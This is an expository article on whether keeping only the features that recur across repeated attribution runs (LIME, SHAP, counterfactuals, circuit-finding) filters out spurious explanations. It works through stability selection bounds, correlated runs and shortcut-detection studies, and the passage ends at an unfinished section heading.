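# Keeping only the features that recur across sampled explanations: does agreement filter out spurious attributions?

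## What is a sampled explanation, and when is a feature in it spurious?

An attribution method is a procedure for finding which features a machine-learning model's output depends on. A feature is any unit an explanation can include, such as a patient's age, a patch of an image, a neuron inside a network, or a claim in a written account of what the network is doing. Many methods contain a random or arbitrary step, so two runs on the same model and input can return different features. A common remedy is to run the method many times and keep only the features that recur.

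A sampled explanation is one of a set of explanations that someone produces by varying something, such as the random numbers inside an attribution method. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) give an example in *S-LIME*. They trained a random forest (a classifier that pools many decision trees, here 500) to tell malignant from benign breast tumours using 30 measurements. They then picked one test case at random and used LIME, a popular attribution method, to list the five measurements that mattered most to the prediction. They ran LIME 100 times with different random numbers, which produced 100 sampled explanations. Only three measurements appeared consistently, even though the forest, the case and the prediction never changed. The other two places on the list went to different measurements from run to run.

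Two runs of the same explanation method can rank entirely different features at the top. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used SHAP, another widely used method, to explain a neural network's confident refusal of a loan. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same network and applicant ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. On a larger credit dataset, with the same type of network, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs.

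### What goes into an attribution method and what comes out

The method takes a trained model, an input (or a whole dataset) and some quantity to explain, such as the predicted probability of "malignant". It returns either a score for every feature or a selected subset of features. To turn scores into a subset, the analyst chooses a number k, which the model does not determine, and keeps the k features with the largest scores, usually ignoring sign. In an example from *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023), the scores are 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2. The second feature ranks first, and with k = 2 the subset also includes the third.

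Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes in response to a small change in each feature. The plain gradient has no random step, so rerunning it gives the same scores. Integrated Gradients refines the plain gradient by averaging it along a path to the input from a neutral starting point that the analyst chooses.

Perturbation methods make larger changes and record what happens. LIME draws random variants of the input, collects the model's predictions on them, gives more weight to variants close to the original, and fits a simple linear model that may use only a few features. Those few features are the explanation. Fresh variants give a slightly different fit, and where two features matter about equally, a slight difference is enough to swap one for the other. SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. For feature i out of d features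 it is

φ(i) = Σ over subsets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the other features take values from other rows of data. The sum is an average of how much feature i adds to every possible group of the others. It has a single exact answer once v is fixed, but the number of groups is 2^(d−1), which for the 16 features in the loan example means 32,768 groups for each feature. Practical versions therefore sample the groups, the rows of data, or both.

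Search-based methods look directly for a small set of features that preserves the output when the analyst removes everything else, or one whose removal destroys the output. Trying every subset is rarely possible, so the search tries only some of them, and the result can depend on where it starts and the order in which it tries them.

These families overlap. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods, including LIME and SHAP, all measure what happens when features are removed. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the method has to replace it with something, such as a zero, a blur, or a value from another example. Different replacements can produce different explanations even when the method involves no randomness.

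The same reasoning applies inside a network. Ablation means removing or zeroing a component and seeing how the output changes. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and copies one internal activation from the second run into the first. If the predicted city moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries information about the city. A circuit is a small subgraph of the network's components that is said to produce a given behaviour. Its edges are the routes by which one component feeds another. Circuit-finding methods typically score or test these edges by patching or ablation and discard those that seem to matter little. An attribution graph is a similar graph for a single input. Its nodes are learned internal features (directions in the network's activity that often match a recognisable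 concept), and its edges show the direct effect of one feature on another.

If two features are redundant, meaning that each can produce the same behaviour without the other, ablating either one changes nothing because the other still produces it. A feature must therefore count as causal if altering it, alone or together with its substitutes, changes the behaviour.

### Counting how often a feature appears

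Suppose there are B sampled explanations, and write S_1 to S_B for the sets of features they name. The inclusion frequency of feature j is the share of sets that contain it:

s(j) = (1/B) Σ 1[j ∈ S_b], summing over b from 1 to B

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The filter keeps feature j if s(j) ≥ τ, for some threshold τ between 0 and 1. The features that pass form the consensus set. At τ = 1 only features present in every explanation pass, and the result is the strict consensus.

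The rule comes from statistics. Barnard (2026), in *RobustModelMaker*, gives the same two formulas for stability selection, Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann's technique of repeatedly resampling a dataset and keeping the variables that a selection procedure picks often enough. By default, Barnard's software keeps those picked at least 70% of the time. Stability selection chooses a model's variables before the final training, whereas attribution tries to find what a finished model uses. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applied the idea to attribution early on, recording how often each feature appeared over repeated LIME runs on one data point.

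If every explanation contains exactly k features, the inclusion frequencies add up to k. In the tumour example, k is 5 and three measurements have frequencies near 1, so the frequencies of the other measurements add up to about 2.

Averaging the scores can rank features differently from filtering by agreement. Suppose feature X appears in all ten runs with a score of 0.1, while feature Y scores 0.9 in two runs and zero in the rest. Their averages are 0.10 and 0.18, so averaging puts Y first, but the filter at τ = 0.7 keeps X and drops Y. Scores can also cancel when averaged. A feature that scores +0.5 in half the runs and −0.5 in the other half averages to zero, even though it appears in every run. Taking the union of the features from all B runs is the same as setting the threshold at 1/B, which misses the fewest features but lets in the most noise.

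Both the average and the consensus set can describe an explanation that no single run produced. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, reconstructed a published procedure for finding disease-related genes and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. The averaged explanation gave a panel of 50 genes. The closest refit contained 23 of them, and no gene on the panel appeared in all 20 refits, so strict consensus would have rejected the whole panel. With a looser threshold of τ = 0.7, each feature may be absent from 30% of the runs, so four features can all pass the filter even if every run lacks at least one of them.

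What s(j) measures depends on what the analyst varied. Hwang and colleagues retrained the model under new random seeds in one set of runs and resampled SHAP's background data in another. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than resampling on their small datasets and less on their large ones. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports that SHAP's scores on two of its datasets were almost identical in every run. When runs vary this little, every frequency is close to 0 or 1 and the filter removes nothing, whatever the quality of the explanation.

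Filtering by agreement selects for stability, which is how little explanations change from one sample to the next. Stability is separate from faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model depends on. Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the model or its input.

### Artefacts and shortcuts

People call a feature "spurious" for two different reasons. Suppose an explanation of a model's prediction on a knee X-ray highlights a hospital's tag in the corner. If the model ignores the tag, the highlight is an artefact of the explanation method, and the explanation is wrong. If the model uses the tag because it tended to accompany arthritis in the training data, the tag is a shortcut. The explanation is then right, and the problem is in the model.

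The recurrence filter is meant to remove artefacts, and it assumes that errors vary from run to run more than real dependencies do. A shortcut that the model relies on is a causal feature, so it should survive the filter. Removing it would hide what an auditor is looking for. A feature therefore cannot be dismissed as an artefact because a radiologist finds it absurd, since knowing what matters in a knee does not establish what matters to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks cannot use human annotations as the ground truth for what a model relies on, but can use a shortcut that researchers plant and then confirm the model uses.

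Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such a test. In datasets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class. To check whether a model had learned the signal, they added it to images that the model placed in other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the class trained with the signal. They classified models that switched more than 85% of the time as relying on the signal, and models that switched less than 10% of the time for every signal as normal.

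The four gradient-based methods in the study highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. The researchers scored each explanation by its similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag, on a scale where unrelated images score close to zero. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the score was 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal model, so the highlight could not be used to tell the two models apart. These scores are averages over images with small standard errors, which suggests that the method produces the highlight consistently, and rerunning a plain gradient would reproduce it exactly. With the blur, every method did poorly at showing the model's actual reliance on it.

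The study also had 200 people rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. When the classifier relied on a planted signal, unwarned participants gave it a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with none, which is some caution but no clear rejection. Among participants who knew about possible spurious signals, only those using TCAV rejected the model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures a model's sensitivity to a concept that the user supplies, so the user has to suspect the right concept first.

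Later work has mostly made the false alarms look worse. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained separate cat-and-dog classifiers on images where a watermark appeared mostly with dogs, images where it was equally common in both classes, and images without it. Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three cases. In a comparison of the first two cases, whether the watermark had carried information about the class explained only 2 to 3% of the variation in that importance. The watermark still had a small effect on classifiers that had never seen one. Their score for separating the classes (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images carried it. Some of the highlighted importance may therefore be real, though hardly enough to explain why the results were so similar for all three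 kinds of classifier.

Newer methods have produced better results. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), the importance assigned to real image concepts fell as a classifier came to depend on a planted shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. But a method that examines only the test image can't highlight a shortcut that is missing from that image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a test image that lacks a patch the model had learned to associate with sheep.

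A more direct approach is to edit the suspected cue out of the input. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, did this for classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in the training data, for example, but a given model may or may not have learned this. They rewrote the sentences to remove each cue while keeping the meaning, then measured how much the prediction changed. Of ten cues that the data supported, the language model BERT used nine and its close relative RoBERTa used six. A list of suspicious correlations in a dataset therefore does not show which ones a particular model has learned as shortcuts.

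Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, applied an agreement rule to the same problem. They trained a sound classifier on applause clips that also contained laughter, and confirmed that its performance dropped when the laughter was absent. They then isolated the stretches of audio that drove its decisions, had six audio-language models describe them, and kept a concept only if at least three of the six produced it. The rule correctly kept "laughter", the shortcut, with five votes, and also kept "applause" with four. For a second classifier, trained on clips without laughter, the rule rejected "laughter" but kept "explosion" with three votes, because three of the models had mistaken the dense noise of clapping for an explosion.

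## Why would genuine features recur more often than artefacts?

Artefacts come from the search that an attribution method runs. Repeating the search and counting how often each feature appears will expose errors that vary between runs, but errors that are the same each time will recur along with the genuine features. A single method can produce both kinds of error, so the case for the filter depends on where the errors come from.

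### How a search produces artefacts

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) describes how LIME explains a prediction from tabular data. LIME generates random variants, which are artificial rows of data, by sampling each feature independently from a bell curve fitted to that feature. It then weights the rows by their closeness to the case. A selection step picks a few features, usually with the lasso (a form of regression that shrinks many coefficients to zero), and a final regression on those features gives their scores.

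Even a feature that the model ignores will correlate slightly with the predictions in a finite sample. With 1,000 equally weighted rows, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.03, which is one over the square root of 1,000. An ignored feature that correlates by chance can therefore displace one with a real but weak effect. Weighting makes this worse in a narrow neighbourhood, because almost every row gets a tiny weight and the fit depends on very few rows. That would explain why LIME became more stable in narrow neighbourhoods when *GLIME* (2023) removed the weights.

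Zhou and colleagues worked out how likely the selection step is to go wrong. The lasso adds features one at a time, and at each step it takes the feature that correlates most with whatever the earlier ones have left unexplained. Suppose two candidates have true correlations c₁ and c₂, with c₁ the larger. The gap measured on n rows is roughly normal, with mean c₁ − c₂ and variance V/n, where V depends on the features and the unexplained remainder. The chance of picking the wrong candidate is then about

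Φ( −(c₁ − c₂) × √(n/V) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the gap is half as wide, LIME needs four times as many rows to keep the same error rate.

They also tried the lasso on a noise-free formula, x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃. With 1,000 random rows per run, x₃ entered ahead of x₂ in about 20% of runs. An explanation limited to two features would have included x₃ instead of x₂ in those runs. But x₃ is a genuine feature, because the formula depends on it almost as much as on x₂. A low inclusion frequency can therefore occur when genuine features have similar effects, as well as when a feature is selected by chance.

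The lasso's one-at-a-time choices resemble a greedy search, which takes the best next step and can miss the best combination. Suppose a model has eleven inputs, A to K. It outputs 1 when A and B are both present, 0.6 when C is present without that pair, and 0 otherwise. An analyst wants the two inputs that best preserve the output. A greedy search picks C first, because A or B alone gives an output of 0. Adding any other input to C brings no improvement, so the search picks the second input at random. C appears in every run, and each of the other ten inputs appears in 10% of them. A and B, the best pair, therefore recur no more often than the eight inputs that the model ignores.

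Starting the search from a random input helps a little. The search then finds the best pair, A and B, whenever it starts from either of them, which raises their frequencies to 19%, compared with 10% for the ignored inputs and 82% for C. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter still keeps only C. Comparing the scores of the finished pairs, which the frequency count ignores, would identify A and B as the best pair, since together they score 1 and no other pair scores above 0.6.

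An optimiser can also find a weakness in the network instead of the part of the image that matters. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest region of a photograph whose deletion makes a classifier's score collapse. Their mask gives every pixel a number between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep), and deletion means replacing the pixel with a constant colour, noise or blur. They adjusted the mask step by step to minimise

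λ × (amount deleted) + (score for the class after deletion)

where λ sets the price of deleting more. In a photograph of a cup, the resulting mask drew fine swirls along the rim. In another photograph, the mask put sharp-edged patterns in the sky and left the pole that it should have deleted. The scores fell because the network reacts strangely to such patterns, which almost never occur in natural photographs. The swirls do reveal something about the network, as Fong and Vedaldi acknowledge, but they give no reason to think that the original prediction depended on the sky.

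They restricted the search by using a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring cells, and shifting the mask by a few random pixels during optimisation. The random shift resembles the recurrence filter but operates during the search. A pattern that fools the network only when it lines up exactly with the image loses its effect when shifted, whereas a mask that deletes the pole still works. The coarse mask and smoothness penalty do more than a recurrence filter could, because they rule out a whole class of spurious patterns before any explanations are compared. Filtering unrestricted runs by recurrence would have helped only if the patterns appeared in different places each time, and a search that starts from the same mask and follows the same gradients will tend to repeat them.

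### Why counting should separate the two

The argument for the filter starts from the inclusion probability p(j), the chance that feature j appears in a single run. If an artefact has an inclusion probability of 0.1 and the runs are independent, it appears in two given runs with probability 0.01 and in three with probability 0.001. A genuine feature with an inclusion probability of 0.8 appears in all three with probability 0.51. With more runs, each feature's inclusion frequency s(j) settles near p(j), so a threshold between 0.1 and 0.8 separates the artefact from the genuine feature.

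Filtering by agreement requires the runs to be independent and genuine features to have higher inclusion probabilities than artefacts. The second condition is reasonable to expect because what the model depends on stays the same when the random numbers change, so it influences every run in the same direction, while chance errors scatter over many candidates. In the tumour example, LIME filled two of its five places inconsistently. If those places had gone at random to any of the other 27 measurements, each would have appeared in about 7% of runs. With only three other measurements, each would have appeared in 67%. The argument is therefore stronger for a model with hundreds of inputs than for one with six.

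The assumption also fails when errors have a common cause, as when three audio models all mistook clapping for an explosion. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* makes the assumption explicit. It proves that a method's features become perfectly distinguishable with enough runs, provided that each feature's scores converge on its true importance, which is uncertain for a real method.

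### Twenty runs and four features

Suppose an analyst makes 20 independent runs and keeps every feature that appears in at least t of them. A feature with inclusion probability p passes with probability

P(pass) = Σ C(20, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(20 − m), summing over m from t to 20

where C(20, m) is the number of ways to choose m runs out of 20. The table gives the result for four kinds of feature. The inclusion probabilities are invented for illustration.

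| Feature | Chance of appearing in one run | Chance of passing at 10 of 20 | Chance of passing at 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine feature | 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.63 |
| Random artefact | 0.1 | 0.000007 | almost 0 |
| Artefact built into the method | 0.9 | almost 1 | 0.96 |
| Genuine feature with a substitute | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.006 |

The filter works very well against random artefacts. Even if 1,000 features each had a 0.1 chance of appearing in a run, at least one of them would pass the lower threshold in fewer than 1% of sets of 20 runs. Guarantees need more careful bounds when the inclusion probabilities are unknown. The feature with a substitute appears in only half the runs because the search sometimes picks the substitute instead, so it has about a 50% chance of passing the lower threshold.

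Raising the threshold to 16 doesn't help here, because the lower threshold already removed the random artefact. It cuts the ordinary genuine feature's chance of passing by more than a third and almost always removes the genuine feature that has a substitute, while the built-in artefact still passes 96% of the time. The built-in artefact has a higher inclusion probability than either genuine feature, so any threshold strict enough to exclude it reliably will exclude them too.

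More runs don't help either. With 200 runs and a threshold of 0.7, the ordinary genuine feature and the built-in artefact each pass with a probability above 0.999, while the genuine feature with a substitute passes less than once in a million attempts. The result is very precise but wrong about two of the four features. Extra runs bring s(j) closer to the inclusion probability, which depends on the model and the attribution method together, but they don't make it a better measure of whether the feature is causal.

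This can happen in practice with LIME. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* reports that LIME often selected features that mattered across the whole dataset over those that mattered near the chosen case, until the researchers sampled ten times closer to that case. Another hundred runs at the original distance would have produced the same wrong list.

### When the runs have something in common

Runs that share an ingredient carry less information than their number suggests. Suppose that, for a given feature, every pair of runs has correlation ρ in whether it includes the feature. The variance of the inclusion frequency is then p(1 − p)/B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ), which is what a smaller number of independent runs would give. That smaller number is the effective number of runs:

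B_eff = B / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between runs, 20 runs are equivalent to about 6.9 independent ones. Making 200 runs raises this only to 9.6, and it cannot exceed 1/ρ = 10 however many runs are made. For a feature that appears half the time, the standard error of s(j) is 0.11 with 20 independent runs and 0.19 with 20 correlated runs.

The correlation is hard to notice within one set of runs. Suppose an analyst draws a set of background rows for SHAP once and reuses it for 20 runs. A feature appears in 90% of runs with half of all possible background sets, and in 10% with the other half. Averaged over background sets, its inclusion probability is 0.5 and the correlation between runs is 0.64, so the 20 runs give about as much information as 1.5 independent runs. But the analyst will see a frequency close to 0.9 or 0.1, and either will look stable. Drawing a fresh background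 set for each run would reveal the problem.

Comparing runs in pairs can create a similar illusion. Hwang and colleagues made five runs per case, which gives ten pairs, but they point out that the pairs are not independent observations because they share runs. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, similarly reduces repeated explanations of one person to a single value before testing for a difference.

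### LIME from run to run

Sampling noise can change which features LIME lists, as Zhou and colleagues found with the tumour classifier. They ran LIME 20 times on one case and compared the feature lists in pairs using the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap between two sets divided by the size of their union. For the top feature alone, the average was 0.61, so the top feature differed in about four pairs out of ten. The average was 1.00 for the top two and top three, so the same two features always came first, though their order changed. It fell to 0.66 for the top four and 0.59 for the top five because the features in the last places varied between runs.

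Whether a feature recurs depends on the length of the list, k. If one of the two leading measurements had come first in 15 runs and the other in 5, the average for the top place would be 0.61, as observed. Neither would pass a threshold of 0.8 with k = 1, but both would have a frequency of 1 with k = 2.

The noise was much greater for a network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements taken over 24 hours, which gives LIME 600 features to choose from. Across 50 patients, the average overlap was 0.54 for the leading feature and 0.34 for the top five. Zhou and colleagues' method, S-LIME, tests at each step whether the gap between the two best candidates is wide enough to trust, and draws more artificial rows if it isn't. With up to 100,000 rows, S-LIME raised the averages to 1.00 and 0.99.

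S-LIME targets the same chance errors as the recurrence filter, but does so by making a single run more precise. It converges on the list that LIME would return with unlimited rows and the same settings. If those settings suit the model badly, the list will be stable but misleading. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features may poorly approximate a network trained on data collected over time, and near-perfect overlap between runs can't rule that out.

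Visani and colleagues built two stability scores for LIME. Their variables index is the average share of features that two runs have in common. When every run names k features and there are many runs, it comes to roughly

(1/k) × Σ s(j)², summing over all features j

so it is high only when most of the frequencies are close to 0 or 1. If three features always appear and four others share the two remaining places equally, the index is (3 + 4 × 0.25)/5 = 0.8. Their other index checks whether a feature's coefficient stays about the same, since a feature can appear every time with a different weight.

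Visani and colleagues tested their two stability indices on a loan applicant whom a credit model had correctly classed as a good payer. They ran LIME ten times, with seven features per explanation, under two choices of neighbourhood width and regression penalty. One choice gave consistent explanations and the other gave a different explanation on almost every call, although the model and the applicant were the same. How often a feature recurred therefore depended partly on the settings. Visani and colleagues add that agreement between calls does not show whether the explanation is close to the model.

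### Counting the features that counterfactuals change

Some methods use a feature's inclusion frequency as its importance score. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) does this with counterfactuals, which are versions of an input altered as little as possible to change the model's decision, such as the same loan application with a higher income. The method generates several counterfactuals for an input and scores each feature by the share of them that change it. Each counterfactual is then a sampled explanation, made up of the features it changes.

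Unlike the features in a LIME list, those in a valid counterfactual can't all be artefacts, because changing them together changes the decision. But how often each feature recurs still depends on how the search works. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and an input where both features equal 1. Reducing either x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49 changes the output. A search for the smallest change will alter x₁ every time, which gives x₁ a frequency of 1 and x₂ a frequency of 0, although x₂ can change the decision alone.

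One way to get several counterfactuals is to restart the search from random points, which can return the same counterfactual again and again. Another method, DiCE, generates a batch together and rewards differences within it. This reward makes the samples depend on one another by design, because once one counterfactual uses a feature, the others score higher by using different ones. It lowers the frequency of a dominant feature and raises the frequencies of minor ones. A frequency threshold of 0.7 is therefore a stricter test for DiCE's counterfactuals than for those from random restarts.

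The difference was large on a German credit dataset with 20 features. For 98% of the applicants tested, DiCE's top two features were the ones LIME ranked 13th and 18th. With random restarts, the top feature was one that LIME ranked 16th. The correlation between DiCE's scores and those of LIME and SHAP was below 0.25, and it was sometimes negative when DiCE produced more counterfactuals.

To check the rankings, Mothilal and colleagues searched for counterfactuals while allowing only one of the three highest-ranked features to change. On the German data, none of LIME's or SHAP's top three features produced counterfactuals in more than half of the attempts, and the rate was often below 30%. When only the features outside the top three could change, the rate was almost 100%. The comparison is lopsided, since it sets 17 features against one, but it does show that the decision responds to features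 LIME ranked low, so they are not all noise.

Counting and averaging can give the same answer. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that counterfactual frequencies equal a form of Shapley value when the counterfactuals meet certain requirements. Small samples are a separate problem, because a frequency estimated from eight counterfactuals has a standard error of up to 0.18 even when the draws are independent. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* ran each method 50 times per case and found that DiCE's rankings for a random forest on one dataset were so unstable that random scores did at least as well on 82% of cases.

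### What an analyst can vary

A set of runs can expose only the errors that depend on whatever changes between them.

| What varies | Errors it can expose | Errors it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed or perturbations | Features that one random draw happened to favour | Anything that the fixed settings or the method put into every run |
| Search restarts | Answers that depend on the starting point or the order of steps | Good answers that no start reaches, and flaws in the quantity that the search optimises |
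| Data sample | Features that hinge on a few rows | Accidents and biases that run through the whole dataset |
| Analysis settings | Features that appear only with one list length, neighbourhood width or replacement value | Errors common to every setting tried |
| Model | Features that matter only to one training run | Flaws in the attribution method, and shortcuts that every model learns from the same data |
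| Attribution method | Artefacts peculiar to one method | Errors that the methods share |

Changing only the perturbations takes little compute, and it leaves more of the method unchanged than other ways of varying the runs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures LIME's consistency on document images by changing the random perturbations while keeping the same division of the page into regions. If that division puts a signature and a blank margin in the same region, it does so in every run, and the margin will recur as often as the signature. The error can be exposed only by dividing the page differently.

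Resampling the data can fail in a similar way. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, generated data in which the outcome depended on one feature, while another feature closely tracked it. They fitted a linear model to each of 100 subsamples, and the models consistently underestimated the importance of the first feature. Subsamples of one dataset share its chance patterns, so agreement among the models did not guard against this. Each explanation may still have been correct for its own model. The error lay in treating the explanations as facts about the process that produced the data.

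Retraining raises the same issue for anyone auditing a particular model. If one trained network relies on a feature that its retrained copies don't, that feature is causal in that network, but a filter across retrained copies would discard it. Such a filter is reasonable for studying what these models usually learn, but using it to explain why the deployed model refused a loan would be a mistake.

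It helps to change one source of randomness at a time. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends training several models under controlled changes to each source and comparing the individual models, because a combined explanation can hide their disagreement. But a source can be hard to isolate. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed meant to control which groups of features SHAP samples had no effect in their setup, so they could not attribute all the variation between their runs to the background data.

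Patel shows how to separate the effect of a setting from random noise. He trained a random forest to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and then froze it. He replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, using three, five or ten bands drawn in two different ways, and explained the same 120 predictions each time. Within each comparison, he used the same random draws for the original and banded ages. He also measured how far the scores moved when only the seed changed, as a baseline. SHAP's score for age moved by 2.4 to 59 times its baseline, depending on the bands. LIME's score moved by more than its own baseline in only two of the six conditions. Banding also changes the forest's input, so some of the movement reflects real changes in its output.

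Even so, the same three features typically ranked highest before and after banding in every condition. An analyst who counted how often age reached the top three would have seen almost no effect from banding, even though it substantially changed how much SHAP attributed to age.

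## How often must a feature recur to be kept?

An analyst who sets a threshold of 0.7 or 0.9 doesn't know how many artefacts will pass it. Statisticians have worked out an upper limit on that number, but for a different problem, choosing which variables to put in a model.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, described a procedure that works with almost any method for selecting variables:

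1. Draw half of the rows in the dataset at random, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on that half and record the features it selects.
3. Repeat with fresh random halves, about 100 times.
4. Keep every feature whose inclusion frequency reaches the threshold.

If the method has an adjustable setting, such as the lasso's penalty, the analyst tries a range of values on each half and uses each feature's highest frequency at any one value. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) supports the view that 100 repetitions are enough for most purposes.

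Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried the procedure on 115 samples of a bacterium, using the activity of 4,088 genes to predict how much vitamin B2 it produced. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so the other 4,082 could carry no real information. A single lasso fit, with its penalty tuned for the best predictions, included 14 of the shuffled genes. When the researchers ranked genes by inclusion frequency instead, at least four of the six intact genes had clearly higher frequencies than the shuffled ones. When they also randomly varied the penalty on each gene, all six did.

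### The limit on false selections

Their limit is

E[V] ≤ q² / ((2τ − 1) × p)

where V is the number of noise features that pass, E[V] is its expected value, q is the average number of features that the method selects from one half of the data, p is the total number of candidate features, and τ is the threshold (π in their paper), which must be above 0.5. A noise feature here is one that has no effect on the outcome in the process that produced the data.

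With p = 1,000 and q = 20, q²/p is 0.4. The limit is then 0.4/0.2 = 2 false selections at a threshold of 0.6, and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 at a threshold of 0.9. Halving q, the number of features selected per run, would divide the limit by four, the same reduction as raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9.

If the method is equally likely to select any of the noise features and does no worse than random guessing overall, the chance that it selects a given noise feature from one half of the data is at most q/p, or 2% in the example. Selections from two halves that share no rows are independent, so the chance that both include that feature is at most (q/p)², or 0.04%.

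Suppose we make many such splits. A feature that appears in 90% of the halves is missing from 10% of them, so at most 20% of the splits can contain a half without it. It must therefore appear in both halves of at least 80% of the splits. In general, a feature with inclusion frequency s appears in both halves in at least a fraction 2s − 1 of the splits, so it can pass the threshold τ only if it appears in both halves in at least a fraction 2τ − 1 of them.

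For a noise feature, the share has an expected value of at most (q/p)². Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative, with expected value m, reaches a level a with probability at most m/a. It follows that

P(a noise feature passes) ≤ (q/p)² / (2τ − 1)

and adding this up over at most p noise features gives the limit on E[V].

The requirement that noise features be equally likely to be picked comes from an assumption called exchangeability, under which swapping the labels of the noise features does not change the probability of any pattern of selections. It fails if, for example, one noise feature closely tracks a real one and the others don't. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than one would wish, but consider the random-guessing assumption harmless. They also tested the limit on false selections using two real biological datasets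 with simulated outcomes. Exchangeability probably failed there, but the number of false selections stayed close to their stated target of 2.5. Their formula allows 4 with the settings they describe, so the procedure did better than the formula required.

Shah and Samworth (2011) removed both assumptions in *Variable selection with error control*. They draw the halves in pairs that share no rows, and their limit holds even for a single pair. But the limit covers features that the method rarely selects, whether or not they are noise. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each run selects 50, and "rarely" means at most 5% of the time. At a threshold of 0.6, the procedure keeps on average at most a quarter as many of these rarely selected features as a single run on half the data would select.

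Shah and Samworth also bound the chance of losing a feature that the method selects often. If the feature's inclusion probability is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3, the chance is at most 0.2²/(1 − 2 × 0.3), or 10%. No single threshold provides both this guarantee and the one against false selections, because this one needs a threshold below 0.5 and the other needs a threshold above 0.5.

The original limit is also conservative, because Markov's inequality allows for distributions that hardly ever occur. With a mild assumption about the shape of the distribution, Shah and Samworth could lower the threshold while keeping the same nominal error control. They compared the two versions on samples of colon tissue, using 1,908 genes to separate tumours from normal tissue. With eight genes selected per run and an error limit of 0.5, the original version kept 1.1 genes on average and the new one kept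 5.1. The resulting classifiers were wrong about 22% of the time with the original version and about 16% with the new one. Under the strictest settings they tried, the original version kept almost no genes.

### Why the limit rarely applies to a finished model

An analyst explaining a single loan decision has no dataset to split in half, but can rerun LIME with fresh perturbations. Those runs are independent once the model and applicant are fixed, so the binomial formula from the previous section gives a feature's chance of passing directly, without the slack that Markov's inequality adds. Retraining the model on halves of its training data would fit the theory better, but it would explain models that nobody is using.

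The closest match is a method that computes one explanation from many examples, as circuit-finding methods do from a set of prompts. Separate halves of the prompts can then give independent selections. *2D Stability Selection* (2026), which extends Shah and Samworth's result to data with added noise, lists two conditions for this independence: the examples must be independent draws from one source, and each half's selection, including the choice of settings, must use only that half. Tuning the method on all the prompts beforehand breaks the second condition.

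The exchangeability assumption is a bigger obstacle, because attribution methods select some artefacts more often than others. Suppose a method selects 20 of 1,000 features per run, always including one artefact, like the hospital tag in the X-ray study. That artefact passes any threshold, so the expected number of false selections is at least 1, but the formula gives an upper bound of 0.5 at a threshold of 0.9. Shah and Samworth's result still holds here, but only because it doesn't cover features that the method selects often.

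The formula is also of little use when there are few features. For the tumour classifier, with 30 measurements and lists of five, it allows 4.2 false selections at a threshold of 0.6 and about 1 at 0.9. False selections can also be hard to define for a neural network. The formula treats a feature as noise only if it has exactly zero effect on the output, which is true of few inputs, so an explanation could be full of trivial features and still contain almost no noise by that definition.

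*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees stability instead of limiting false selections. On each run, the procedure deletes random examples from the dataset and finds a circuit using the rest. It certifies a component as in or out of the circuit if the runs are consistent enough, and otherwise abstains. Edits to the dataset up to a stated size cannot change a certified result. This protects against conclusions that depend on a few examples, but not against artefacts built into the method.

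### Percentiles across sampled networks

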